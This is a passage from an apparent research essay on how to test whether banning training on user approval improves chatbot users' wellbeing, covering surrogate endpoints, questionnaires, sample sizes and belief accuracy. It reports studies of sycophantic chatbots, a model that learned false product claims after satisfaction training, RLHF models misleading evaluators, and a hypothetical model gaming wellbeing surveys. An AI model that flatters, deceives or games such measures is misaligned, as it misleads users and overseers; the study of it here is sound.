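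User feedback also helped OpenAI recognise the mistake within two days, which suggests that users can judge these models. People who had liked individual replies, or people similar to them, objected once they saw how the model behaved in general. The A/B tests might have caught the problem, while still leaving the verdict to users, if one endpoint had been participants' opinion of the model's character after a week, perhaps with examples of its replies to other people.

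### Better ratings and fewer apologies

OpenAI did not measure how the agreeable model affected people's decisions. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured this for personal conflicts in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, which reports three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes from a Reddit forum where readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong. They then read a reply that either sided with the writer or agreed with the forum. In the third, 800 people had an eight-round conversation with a chatbot about a conflict from their own lives.

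The researchers created the two chatbots by giving GPT-4o different instructions, not by training it differently. According to a preprint of the work (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), one version was told to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other was told to treat them as the opposite. The table shows the results of the live chats. The first three outcomes are on seven-point scales, and the last averages several questions on the same scale. The effect sizes are estimates calculated from the published confidence intervals.

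| Outcome after the live chat | Approving minus disapproving chatbot (95% interval) | Approximate d |
|---|---|---|
| Rated quality of the replies | +0.46 (0.27 to 0.66) | 0.3 |
| Likelihood of using the chatbot again | +0.61 (0.33 to 0.88) | 0.3 |
| Belief that one was in the right | +1.03 (0.81 to 1.26) | 0.6 |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | −0.49 (−0.75 to −0.22) | −0.3 |

A developer would pick the approving chatbot if the registered endpoint were rated quality or likely return, but the disapproving one if it were willingness to repair. The imagined disputes showed the same pattern, with larger effects on willingness to repair (−1.34 and −1.04 points). In an exploratory analysis of messages written to the other person in the dispute, 75% of participants who had read a disapproving reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an approving one. Ibrahim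 and colleagues also found that people tended to choose a sycophantic chatbot over the alternatives, so an endpoint based on users' choice would have favoured the sycophantic chatbot too.

An unrepaired quarrel is probably a harm in the imagined disputes, since most outside readers thought the writer was at fault. The live chats are harder to interpret because the researchers deliberately asked about ambiguous conflicts, and the disapproving chatbot treated everyone as being in the wrong. Some of those people presumably had nothing to apologise for, and for them the approving chatbot may have given the better advice. The experiment had no neutral version, because people tended to read neutral replies as approval. A training restriction would probably produce a much smaller contrast than these two sets of instructions did.

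The live experiment is strong evidence that satisfaction and users' intentions can move in opposite directions. It is only moderate evidence that sycophancy leaves people worse off, because Cheng and colleagues asked about intentions right after the chat and did not check whether anyone made up with a friend.

In one of the experiments with imagined disputes, the researchers told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. Participants who thought a person wrote it rated the same text 0.64 points higher in quality and their likelihood of returning 0.67 points higher. The attribution had no significant effect on their willingness to repair the conflict or their belief that they were right. Satisfaction can therefore rise by more than half a point without any detectable change in what people intend to do about the conflict.

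### When an early measure can replace a later one

Medical researchers have long faced the same problem. In trials of AIDS drugs they could measure the amount of virus in the blood well before they could compare deaths. An early measure that stands in for the outcome of interest is a surrogate endpoint. In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice set out a condition for using one, and Bibaut, Kallus and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Term Causal Inference with Imperfect Surrogates*, describe it as the most common starting point for estimating long-term effects from short trials. Let Z be the arm, S the surrogate and Y the later outcome. The condition is

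P(Y | S, Z) = P(Y | S)

Satisfaction passes the test as a stand-in for lasting benefit if, once you know how satisfied a user was, knowing which model they used tells you nothing more about how they will be doing later. It clearly fails this test in the shopping experiment. The two groups of shoppers gave almost the same average rating at the end of the chat, yet one group made far better purchases, so the same rating meant something different depending on the model.

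A simple linear version shows what can go wrong:

E[Y | S, Z] = a + b·S + c·Z

Here b is the later benefit associated with one more point of satisfaction, and c is the arm's effect on the later outcome by other routes. If the restriction changes average satisfaction by τ_S, its total effect on the later outcome is b·τ_S + c. Prentice's condition requires c to be zero. In the live chats of Cheng and colleagues, approval raised rated quality and lowered willingness to repair. If happier users are at least as willing to repair, so that b is zero or more, then c must account for the whole loss.

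A single rating will rarely carry everything that matters, so researchers often combine several early measures into a surrogate index. They take past users whose later outcomes are known and fit a model that predicts the later outcome from early measures S and background characteristics X:

h(S, X) = E[Y | S, X]

They then calculate h for everybody in the new trial and compare the arms' averages. For a chatbot, S might include the rating, the length of the chat and whether the user came back within a week. This comparison correctly estimates the effect on the later outcome if the early measures capture every way the model affects that outcome, no unmeasured factor affects both the early measures and the later outcome, and the relationship in the past data still holds in the new trial.

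An unmeasured cause can even reverse the answer, which is known as the surrogate paradox. Bibaut and colleagues describe how this could happen at a streaming service, and it is easy to put numbers on their example. Suppose half the subscribers have plenty of free time. They watch a lot, seldom cancel, and become 0.5 percentage points more likely to stay for each extra weekly hour they watch. The other half are busy, watch less and cancel more often, and each extra hour makes them 10 points more likely to stay. A new design adds two hours a week for the first half and takes half an hour from the busy half. Average viewing changes by

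0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 0.5 = +0.75 hours

and the share of subscribers who stay changes by

0.5 × (2 × 0.5) − 0.5 × (0.5 × 10) = −2 percentage points.

Watching more makes everybody more likely to stay, and the design affects cancellations only through viewing. Yet viewing rises while the service loses subscribers. An index fitted to past viewing would predict a gain, because people who watched more stayed longer. If the service knew who was busy and included this in X, the index could correctly predict the loss. A chatbot trial can take the equivalent precaution by asking participants about loneliness, experience with AI and reasons for use before they start chatting.

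Huang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments*, point out that a standard surrogate index estimates the later effect of a treatment that has already stopped, but some product changes are permanent. Write Y(1, 0) for the outcome of someone who uses a new model for two weeks and then goes back to the old one, Y(1, 1) for someone who keeps using the new one, and Y(0, 0) for someone who uses the old one throughout. The index estimates the average of Y(1, 0) − Y(0, 0), while the developer wants to know the average of Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 0). Their method projects the early measures forward one period at a time. In two WeChat experiments with more than a million users each, it reduced bias by about 60% on average compared with simpler forecasts. But it needs early measures that carry the effect from each period to the next, and satisfaction can change with use. In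 the four-week steering experiment by Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, participants' liking for the chatbot declined.

### What online platforms have found

*Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) examines how often a short test gives the wrong answer, using 200 tests of Netflix's personalisation algorithms with 1,098 test arms. The researchers predicted each arm's effect over 63 days from the first 14 days of data, then compared the prediction with the effect Netflix later measured. The two led to the same statistical conclusion about 95% of the time. No change that would have been launched on the basis of the early prediction proved significantly harmful over the full 63 days.

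These results are encouraging, but the 95% agreement should be compared with the 79% that would come from always predicting "no clear effect", since about 79% of the two-month results were not statistically significant. The paper also reports that 86.5% of the index's results were non-significant, which would limit agreement to 92.5%, so at least one of these figures must be slightly off. The two-month data supported 79% of the launches indicated by the index, and the index detected 65% of the improvements that the two-month test detected. This is a reasonable trade-off for Netflix because shorter tests let it try more ideas.

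The Netflix result provides little evidence about whether ratings predict benefit, because the early and later measures were of the same quantity. Zhang and colleagues predicted a daily average over 63 days from its values in the first 14, which make up 22% of the period they were predicting. The equivalent for a chatbot would be to predict wellbeing at two months from wellbeing at two weeks. That may well work, but it is different from predicting wellbeing from thumbs-up ratings.

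*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports the views of 26 experts, most of them from 15 online platforms. Most of the experts did not think effects commonly change sign between the short and the long run. Microsoft's researchers had looked for a statistically significant effect that later became significant in the opposite direction and found none. The experts also thought published work exaggerates the problem, because reversals make better stories.

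They did name some exceptions: aggressive efforts to make money from players of online games, certain pricing experiments, and changes to how a platform weighs the quality of content. Facebook once switched off several quality filters, including those against clickbait, for a random group of users. After a month the group was more active by most measures and saw about 0.4% more posts and adverts. After two years it was less active than other users. When YouTube demoted "trashy" videos, watch time was down by 0.5% after three weeks but had overtaken the comparison group's by three months.

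A ban on rewarding users' ratings is more like these changes than like an ordinary product tweak. It removes an incentive to produce things that people like at first sight, so short-term measures are likely to make it look worse than it is. This argument relies on an analogy, and the platforms' long-run outcome was how much people used the product, not whether they benefited from it. People could keep using a chatbot for years even if it gave them bad advice. Sigerson and colleagues also acknowledge that systematic public evidence on how effects develop over time is scarce, and that companies tend to end tests early when the effects are very large.

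### What happens after training on the measure

In most of these platform experiments, engineers changed the product and then looked at the early measure, whereas in the experiment considered here, the unrestricted arm uses a model trained to raise that measure. Sigerson and colleagues report one expert's example of how training for the measure can make a forecast fail. Suppose people who are active on day 7 are usually still active on day 60. If a team sends everybody a notification every seven days, activity on day 7 will rise, but the old relationship will no longer predict activity on day 60.

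Training can do the same without anyone intending it. Suppose satisfaction depends equally on how useful a chatbot is, H, and how charming it is, C, while charm does some harm later because it makes people accept bad advice:

S = H + C

Y = H − 0.5·C

Suppose user satisfaction with a chatbot equals its usefulness plus its charm, while lasting benefit equals its usefulness minus half its charm. Existing chatbots differ a lot in usefulness (variance 1) and little in charm (variance 0.1), and the two are uncorrelated. Across those chatbots, satisfaction and benefit have a correlation of 0.89, and each extra point of satisfaction goes with 0.86 points of benefit. A developer now trains one of them on satisfaction. Charm is easier to improve, so it rises by 0.8 and usefulness by 0.2. Satisfaction rises by a full point, which predicts a benefit gain of 0.86 from the old data, but benefit actually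 falls by 0.2. A trial judged by the forecast would favour the unrestricted arm by a wide margin even though the restricted arm is better. If usefulness rose by 0.8 and charm by 0.2 instead, the forecast would be roughly right, because the real gain would be 0.7. The forecast's accuracy therefore depends on which quality is easier to improve through training.

Meta's experience suggests that it is easier to earn hearts by making replies more charming than by making them more accurate. Han and colleagues found that the replies that had earned hearts included encouraging messages, friendly endings and factual answers that seemed correct. But the reward model they trained on those hearts was poor at telling factual replies from non-factual ones. It could reliably reward warmth and farewells but could hardly reward accuracy, so there was little chance that training would increase hearts by making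 answers more accurate.

Even if the link between hearts and retention survived training intact, it would imply only a tiny gain in retention. The most heavily trained model raised the share of replies with a heart by only 0.028 percentage points. If hearts caused people to stay, with every 10-point increase raising the odds by 8%, this would raise the odds of staying by about 0.02%. With half of all users staying, a trial would need more than a billion people per arm to detect the difference. The published results don't include retention for each arm. Those figures could hardly confirm a gain that small, but they might show a loss if the farewells drove people away.

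The shopping study comes closest to a direct test, because Liang and colleagues varied training and measured both the early rating and the later result. Training on the early rating stopped it from predicting the later result, though in a setting where this could easily happen.

Work on simpler AI systems points the same way. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) compared agents early in training with agents that had reached the highest score on an imperfect reward. Training often lowered the reward that the designers cared about. Yet in three of the four environments tested, the two rewards were still positively correlated across the trained agent's own runs, though less strongly than before. A chatbot trial therefore has to compare outcomes between arms as well as among users within one arm, because the unrestricted model could leave its users worse off on average even if its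 happier users are better off than its less happy ones.

A correlation measured before training offers little protection, because training changes the system's behaviour. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines a usable stand-in by its correlation with the true reward under a base policy, meaning the system's behaviour before it is optimised. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) proposes training against the worst reward that would still have the same correlation, which improved worst-case results in several test environments. A developer could use such a method as a restriction, though nobody appears to have tested it on outcomes for chatbot users.

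Approval signals can fail in different ways. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write up to 32 replies to each of 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering answers, and used the preference model to choose the best. Choosing from more replies did not much change how often the chosen reply was disempowering. Users' raw thumbs ratings, by contrast, were higher for conversations with disempowering potential. Restricting the use of raw user ratings may therefore matter more than restricting preference training in general.

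Researchers who want to use satisfaction as a surrogate can check it by measuring both satisfaction and the later outcome in at least one full-length trial of a restriction, then estimating c in the linear equation above. A value clearly different from zero is evidence against the surrogate. A value near zero is only weak evidence for it, because an unmeasured cause such as loneliness can hide a real effect. Sigerson and colleagues note that learning an index from experiments requires at least as many long experiments as the index has components, so an index built from a rating, chat length and return within a week would need at least three. They also warn that an index learned from one kind of change may fail for another. Retraining the model on a new signal is another kind of change, so a developer who does this would need to check the index again.

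## Reported wellbeing

Ratings are usually supposed to predict later wellbeing, which a trial can measure by asking people how they are. Their answers depend on the period they are asked about. Someone who has just finished a pleasant chat may be in a good mood but as lonely as they were a month ago. A trial therefore needs separate endpoints for mood after a session and lasting psychosocial health (a person's emotional state and social ties over weeks).

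Mood measured straight after a conversation can suggest a harm or benefit that later measures of wellbeing or health do not show. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), 2,302 people in the UK talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies. Straight after the chat, the advice group scored roughly 0.09 standard deviations lower than the control group on a combined wellbeing factor (95% interval −0.15 to −0.03). Two to three weeks later, the difference was −0.02 (−0.07 to 0.04). In the steering experiment by Kirk and colleagues, a friendlier model improved people's mood after conversations but had no detectable effect on their health a month later.

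### What the questionnaires ask

Kirk and colleagues gave participants four standard questionnaires before and after the month. The PHQ and GAD items come from longer screening tests for depression and anxiety.

| Questionnaire | What it asks | Period | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| WHO-5 | How often five positive statements applied, such as "I have felt calm and relaxed" | Last two weeks | 0–100, higher is better |
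| PHQ and GAD, two items each | How often low mood, loss of interest, nervousness or uncontrollable worry bothered the person | Last two weeks | 0–12, higher is worse |
| UCLA loneliness, eight items | How often the person feels, for example, that they lack companionship | No fixed period | 8–32, higher is lonelier |
| Lubben social network, six items | How many relatives and friends the person hears from, confides in and could call on for help | Contact at least once a month | 0–30, higher is better connected |

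These recall periods limit when researchers can usefully administer the scales. A WHO-5 completed one week after the start of a trial covers the first week of the trial and the week before it. The Lubben scale counts a friend seen once a month the same as one seen daily, so a person could see their friends half as often without any change in score.

*Perceived stress precedes declines in Well-being*, a study of hospital employees, gives 10 points as the threshold for a clinically relevant change on the WHO-5. That threshold applies to individuals, whereas trials compare averages. If the standard deviation is 20 points, a difference of 0.05 standard deviations is one point. An average difference of that size could mean that everyone changed by one point, or that one person in ten changed by 10 points and the rest didn't change.

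The questionnaires also overlap. *Supportive Text Messaging and Peer Support for Patients*, a trial with people leaving psychiatric hospital, cites a correlation of −0.73 between the WHO-5 and the PHQ-9. Kirk and colleagues therefore combined all the items into two scores. The emotional health score draws mainly on the WHO-5 and the depression and anxiety items, and the social health score on loneliness and social connection. This leaves fewer endpoints to choose between after seeing the data, but readers can no longer convert the result directly into points on a familiar scale.

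### Four weeks with a friendlier model

For their month-long experiment, Kirk and colleagues recruited 2,028 UK adults, representative of the census by age, gender and race, and randomly assigned each to one of the five steering strengths. At −1 the model's replies were cold and formal, and at +1 they were warm and included jokes and claims to have feelings and experiences. Participants talked to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomised whether participants discussed personal matters or UK policy, and whether the model had memory of earlier chats.

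The main comparison is between the two positive strengths, pooled, and the two negative ones. The PRISM-X experiment suggests that training on users' approval makes a model friendlier. If so, the friendlier models are a rough stand-in for the unrestricted arm.

| Endpoint | Friendlier minus colder models (95% interval) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Engagingness, first session (0–100) | +11 | Friendlier |
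| Engagingness, twentieth session (0–100) | +4 | Friendlier, by much less |
| Helpfulness, month's average (0–100) | +0.2 (−1.9 to 2.3) | No clear difference |
| Mood after conversations (percentage points) | +2.5 (1.4 to 3.7) | Friendlier |
| Separation distress (0–100) | +6.0 | Colder, if distress counts as a harm |
| Intention to seek AI companionship (0–100) | +5.8 (3.2 to 8.5) | Depends on whether that is good for the user |
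| Emotional health after a month (SD units) | 0.00 (−0.05 to 0.05) | No difference |
| Social health after a month (SD units) | +0.04 (−0.02 to 0.10) | No clear difference |

The friendlier models' lead in engagingness shrank because participants' ratings of them fell by 0.17 points per session, while ratings of the colder models rose by 0.19.

Separation distress is the hardest measure to interpret. It is a single weekly question about whether people feel sad that the week's conversations are over, and they may feel sad simply because they enjoyed them. Kirk and colleagues consider it a warning because it rose over the month while participants felt less and less understood by the model. They also found that distress rose while liking fell in 23% of participants. They estimate that giving 23 people a friendlier model instead of a colder one produces one additional case of this pattern. But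 they classified people by the direction of their individual trends, which a few noisy answers can reverse, and there is no evidence that people with the pattern were worse off. Separation distress is a sensible secondary endpoint, but using it as the primary one would assume that attachment to a chatbot is bad for people, which the trial should test.

The questionnaires detected no effect of friendliness on emotional health, but they did detect a small effect of topic in the same participants. Those assigned to personal conversations ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those assigned to policy debates (−0.06, interval −0.11 to −0.01). This makes the friendliness result more convincing, because it shows that the questionnaires could detect a small effect.

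Steering changed sycophancy as well as warmth. In tests at a slightly wider range of strengths, the model's sycophancy score rose from 37% at −1.5 to 89% at +1.5. A restriction on training would probably produce a much smaller difference, so its effect on emotional health over a month of short daily chats is also likely to be small. The experiment is weaker evidence about people who spend hours a day with a chatbot or who start out in distress.

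### Changing the topic, the voice or the access

Three other trials varied neither training nor friendliness, but they help to show what size of effect to expect.

In the advice trial by Luettgau and colleagues, about 76% of people who had discussed a personal problem later reported following the chatbot's advice, compared with 60% of those who had discussed hobbies. The conversations evidently influenced what people did, or at least what they said they did, but the two groups reported the same wellbeing at follow-up. The trial does not show that such conversations are useless, because both groups had talked to the same model.

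In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They varied the mode (text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice) and the type of conversation (open-ended, personal or non-personal). The current version of the paper reports no significant effect of the assigned condition on loneliness, socialising, emotional dependence or problematic use. People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes in every condition.

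The largest contrast is between having AI and not having it. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited 625 active ChatGPT users in the United States, most of whom used it chiefly for practical tasks. A browser extension blocked AI assistants for two weeks in one group and one day in the other. The two-week group became less lonely relative to the one-day group, by 0.10 standard deviations (p = 0.03), and met more people in person. Some participants said they asked relatives or colleagues for help they would otherwise have sought from AI. Two weeks after the block ended, the gap in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations. The trial found no significant effect on emotional state or broader wellbeing.

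That trial varied access, so it cannot show what a differently trained model would do, but it helps indicate how large an effect to expect. If removing AI altogether for two weeks changes loneliness by a tenth of a standard deviation, a change in the model's manner will probably change it by less. The effect could be larger if the model were bad enough to do more harm than an ordinary one, but a trial of a restriction should be able to detect an effect of about 0.05 standard deviations. Ibrahim and colleagues found a somewhat larger effect of sycophancy on satisfaction with social contacts, but that measure was exploratory.

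### Why heavy use says little about the arm

Studies have repeatedly linked heavy use to poor wellbeing. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a platform for chatting with invented characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. Those who were still deeply engaged reported lower wellbeing and less time with other people. But the researchers measured later engagement, time with others and wellbeing in the same survey, so the results are equally consistent with chatbots displacing friends and with lonely people turning to chatbots. Engagement at the start had no direct association with wellbeing a year later once the researchers adjusted for the other factors.

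Even in a randomised trial, a link between chat time and wellbeing does not show that chatting affects wellbeing, because participants choose how much to chat. Suppose half the people in each arm are lonely and score 40 on a wellbeing scale, the other half are content and score 60, and neither model affects anyone's wellbeing. In the restricted arm, lonely people chat for 30 minutes a day and content people for 10. Everyone in the unrestricted arm chats for five minutes longer because that model is more engaging.

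Both arms average 50, and the true effect is zero. Within each arm, however, every extra minute goes with one point less wellbeing:

restricted arm: wellbeing = 70 − minutes

unrestricted arm: wellbeing = 75 − minutes

Only the plain difference between the arms gives the unrestricted model's true effect on users' scores. An analyst who applies that slope to the five extra minutes will wrongly conclude that the model lowers users' scores by five points. One who controls for minutes will wrongly conclude that it raises them by five points, because the unrestricted arm scores higher at any given number of minutes.

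A March 2025 version of the paper by Fang and colleagues made the second mistake. It adjusted for daily use and reported that people with voice chatbots were less lonely than people with text chatbots. The voice groups had also used the chatbot for longer, at 5.6 and 6.2 minutes a day compared with 4.4 for the text group. As in the example, adjusting for use can make the more engaging version look better even when it has no effect on wellbeing.

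Two further results suggest caution about treating the link as causal. In the trial by Zhao and colleagues, people who had used AI for more time each day gained no more from giving it up than lighter users did, although people who had held an account for longer did gain more. In the advice trial, participants who said they had followed the chatbot's advice reported a rise in wellbeing, but so did people who had followed advice about their hobbies. Luettgau and colleagues suggest that people who are ready to make changes may both follow advice and feel better, or that some participants report both because they think the researchers expect it.

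### How many people a trial needs

For two arms of equal size and a two-sided test at the 5% level, the number of people needed per arm is

n = 2 · (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

Here d is the true effect size. The 1.96 sets the false-positive rate at 5%, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting the difference (its power). Because d is squared, halving the effect size quadruples the required sample size.

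Much of the variation in wellbeing existed before anyone opened the chatbot. If researchers measure it at the start and adjust for it, they remove the part that the baseline predicts. When the baseline and the final score correlate at r, the requirement falls to

n ≈ 15.7 · (1 − r²) / d²

| True difference d | People per arm, no baseline | People per arm, baseline with r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 175 | 90 |
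| 0.10 | 1,570 | 800 |
| 0.05 | 6,280 | 3,200 |

The adjustment works better than analysing each person's change. Analysing change multiplies the required sample size by 2(1 − r), which is 0.6 at r = 0.7, so when r is below 0.5 the trial must be larger than one with no baseline.

A correlation of 0.7 is plausible over a month but not guaranteed. *Perceived stress precedes declines in Well-being* reports a stability of 0.715 for the WHO-5 across three occasions. If that figure describes the average of the three, as its notation suggests, the agreement between any two occasions is only about 0.46, and adjusting for the baseline would cut the required sample size by a fifth instead of a half. Researchers should estimate the correlation from a pilot of the same length as the trial. They also have to allow for drop-out. If 80% of participants finish, a trial that needs 3,200 per arm has to enrol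 4,000.

Most existing trials were designed to detect much larger effects. *Tailored to you* planned for 380 people per arm to detect a difference of 0.30, using a stricter significance threshold and 90% power. Zhao and colleagues also planned to detect a difference of 0.3. This target is reasonable for attitudes towards a chatbot, which can change in days, but it is probably six times too high for wellbeing.

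### When "no difference" is informative

A non-significant result can mean that the effect is tiny or that the trial was too small to detect it. Readers can use the confidence interval to distinguish the two. For emotional health, Kirk and colleagues can rule out, with 95% confidence, a difference of more than about 0.05 standard deviations in either direction. An interval of that width corresponds to 80% power to detect a true difference of about 0.07 standard deviations. Without the baseline scores, groups of this size would have given an interval about twice as wide.

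The null result for broader wellbeing in the study by Zhao and colleagues is less informative. Two weeks after the block, the group that had gone without AI scored 0.065 standard deviations higher (p = 0.32). The p-value implies an interval of roughly −0.06 to 0.19, so the data are compatible with no benefit and with a benefit larger than the one the trial found for loneliness. The abstract by Fang and colleagues reports a null result without an interval. With about 327 people per mode and a baseline correlation of 0.7, their trial would have had 80% power only for differences of 0.16 standard deviations or more.

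Whether a drop of 0.05 standard deviations is small enough to ignore depends on how many people use the product. Suppose wellbeing follows a bell curve and a score 1.5 standard deviations below average marks serious trouble. Lowering everyone's score by 0.05 standard deviations raises the share below that line from 6.7% to 7.4%, or about 6,700 more people per million. A company with a hundred million users might reasonably want to avoid that, even though no single user would notice the shift. Even the experiment by Kirk and colleagues only just rules out a drop of this size.

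Null results about individual harm need even closer scrutiny, because rare events provide little information. Luettgau and colleagues counted people whose score on the two-item depression or anxiety scale crossed the clinical threshold of 3 out of 6, or worsened by at least 2 points. The rate was about 6–8% in every condition. If participants were spread evenly over the nine conditions, however, the control group had only about 250 people, and the trial would have been likely to detect only a rise of around five percentage points or more. A trial would need nearly 11,000 people per arm to distinguish 7% from 8% reliably.

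### Drop-out, expectations and moving standards

Drop-out can undo the balance that random assignment creates between arms. Kirk and colleagues kept 91% of participants who had at least one conversation, with no sign that drop-out differed between arms. In the study by Zhao and colleagues, 86% of the two-week group completed the final survey, compared with 74% of the one-day group, possibly because the two-week group could earn an $80 bonus and the one-day group less than $6.

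Drop-out could account for some of the result, but probably not all of it. Suppose everyone who stayed in the one-day group would also have stayed in the two-week group. Then about 13.5% of the two-week finishers would have left had they been in the one-day group. If these people's loneliness had fallen by g standard deviations more than other finishers' for reasons unrelated to AI, they would create a false effect of 0.135 · g. To explain the whole 0.10 effect, g would have to be about 0.73, which is a large difference. The researchers also reweighted the data to allow for the unequal losses and got similar estimates.

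Participants may also guess what researchers hope to find and answer accordingly. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave some students an AI app called Flourish and put others on a waiting list. After six weeks, the app users reported more positive emotion (d = 0.33) and had become less lonely relative to the waiting-list group, but the app had no significant effect on negative emotion, depression or anxiety. The instructions had described Flourish as a "science-based well-being app", and students on the waiting list knew they had not received it. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot rule out an effect of expectations. Two of them work for the company that makes the app, and a third advises it and holds shares. The benefit may be real, since the app was designed to encourage people to connect with others, but the trial cannot separate it from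 participants' wish to give helpful answers.

A trial of a restriction is less exposed to this problem, because both arms get a chatbot and the researchers can describe it to everyone in the same words. Some users will still notice that theirs is unusually flattering or blunt. Asking participants at the end which version they think they had, and what they think the study was about, shows how many guessed. Behavioural records can also help check self-reports, if they are precise enough. Two weeks after the block, Zhao and colleagues found that the two-week group reported spending less time on AI than the one-day group (0.43 standard deviations, p < 0.001). Logs from the participants who shared them showed no significant difference in time on ChatGPT, but that estimate was far too imprecise to contradict the self-reports.

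People's standards of comparison can also change, which psychologists call response shift. Someone who spends a month with an always attentive chatbot may start to find their friends inattentive and report more loneliness, although the friends have not changed. An equal shift in both arms leaves the difference between them unaffected, but a flattering model might raise standards in only one arm. Researchers can ask participants at the end to rate how they were at the start and compare this with their original answer, though people may misremember. They can also have everyone rate the same short description of a fictional person's social life at the start and end, since a change in those ratings reveals a change in standards. Counts, such as the number of friends someone met last week, are less affected by shifting standards. Someone who is disappointed because they now expect more from their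 friends may still be worse off in a way that matters, so researchers should report the corrected result alongside the main result, not in place of it.

### Training a model on wellbeing

Developers could train models on users' wellbeing instead of their approval. *Position* proposes that providers offer at least one opt-in mode built for long-term wellbeing. Users who agree would answer follow-up questions days or weeks later. Developers would first use the answers to evaluate models and, once the answers had been validated, to train them. The paper discusses objections that the follow-ups would be noisy and intrusive and that the mode would impose someone's idea of a good life. It replies that participation would be voluntary, that the model would explain its pushback, and that users could overrule it or switch the mode off.

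Noise is a bigger obstacle than *Position* acknowledges. If a month with a markedly different model changes emotional health by less than 0.05 standard deviations, the effect of a single reply is far too small to detect in a user's questionnaire answers. *Position* suggests training a second model to predict a conversation's outcome from its early part, or scoring each reply for behaviour that psychologists associate with wellbeing, such as separating emotional support from agreement. Both methods are practical, but they train the chatbot on a surrogate, with all the problems that surrogates bring.

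If a developer trains a model on WHO-5 answers, the WHO-5 becomes harder to use as a trial endpoint, because the trained arm has the same advantage on it that heart-trained models had on hearts. The model could get high scores by improving users' lives, but also by bringing up pleasant memories just before a survey is due, teaching users to describe themselves as calm, or annoying unhappy users until they stop responding.

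Switching to another questionnaire protects the trial only partly. The WHO-5 and the PHQ-9 have a correlation of −0.73, so they share about half their variance, and some of that comes from how people answer questions about themselves. A model that had learned to change how people describe their feelings would improve scores on both. The trial would be safer if researchers sent the questionnaires outside the app, at times the model cannot predict, and included at least one outcome that does not depend on the user's own description, such as a close friend's report or days absent from work.

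Evaluating models on users' answers, the other half of the proposal, has none of these drawbacks, provided the answers never reach the training data. A developer who wants to use answers for both training and evaluation could divide users at random, train on one group's answers and test on the other's. That would prevent the model from memorising particular people's responses, but the model could still learn tricks that work on everyone, so the outside measures would remain necessary.

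## Accuracy of users' beliefs

When a question has a known answer, researchers can compare users' beliefs with it, whereas they can't check a user's loneliness score against an outside record. They should ask the questions after the conversation, with the chatbot closed, because otherwise users can copy its answers without believing them.

### True statements and false beliefs

The accuracy of a chatbot's text is easier to measure than the accuracy of users' beliefs, since grading replies requires no users. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) graded models from their earlier shopping research. They controlled the information each model had about whether the cheapest product had the feature the customer wanted, then checked what the model claimed. Before training for user satisfaction, Llama-3-8B claimed that the product had the feature in 11.8% of cases where its information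 showed the product lacked it, and in 20.9% of cases where it had no information. After training, the figures were 67.9% and 84.5%.

This is strong evidence that the training made the text less truthful, but it doesn't show how many customers would believe the claims. Grading text can also miss paltering, which means misleading people with true statements. In one of the paper's examples, a chatbot mentions an investment fund's strong past returns but leaves out its high risks. Counting false statements would miss this. Graders could look for misleading omissions instead, but the people who labelled replies for the study hardly agreed on what was misleading or empty, scoring 0.03 to 0.18 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Asking customers how likely they think the fund is to lose money doesn't require anyone to judge whether the reply was misleading.

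The paper's Bullshit Index is an even less direct measure of what users believe. It is one minus the absolute value of the correlation between the probability a model assigns to a statement and whether it asserts the statement. A model that always asserted the opposite of what it held to be true would therefore score as well as an honest one. The researchers use the sign of the correlation to tell the two apart, so a trial that registered only the index could not distinguish them.

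### Scoring confidence

A true-or-false quiz misses changes in how sure people are. Researchers can instead ask participants, before and after they use the chatbot, for the probability that each statement is true. The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, turns each answer into a measure of error:

Brier score = (p − o)²

Here p is the stated probability, and o is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. A perfect answer scores 0, the worst scores 1, and answering 50% always scores 0.25. If a user's belief in a false claim rises from 60% to 90%, their score worsens from 0.36 to 0.81, whereas a true-or-false quiz would record the same wrong answer both times.

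People also get their best expected score by reporting the chance they believe. Someone who thinks the chance is q and reports p expects a score of q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is lowest when p = q. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property proper.

Suppose a flattering chatbot conveys no information but raises everyone's confidence in their own answer from 60% to 90%. Brier scores improve by 0.15 for users who were right (from 0.16 to 0.01) and worsen by 0.45 for users who were wrong (from 0.36 to 0.81). The average score therefore improves if users start out right more than 75% of the time. On easy enough questions, flattery would improve the average score even though users had learned nothing about the answers.

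A trial can compare the two arms' average scores after use, adjusting for their scores before use. The first round of questions may affect people, for example by making them commit to an answer. Researchers can check this by omitting that round for a random subset of each arm.

### Evaluators and a model trained on approval

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports an early test of how training on approval affects people's judgement. The test compared models before and after reinforcement learning. In a reading task, 35 evaluators had three minutes to decide which of two answers about a long passage was right, with the model's answer and argument available to them. In a programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether the model's program was correct.

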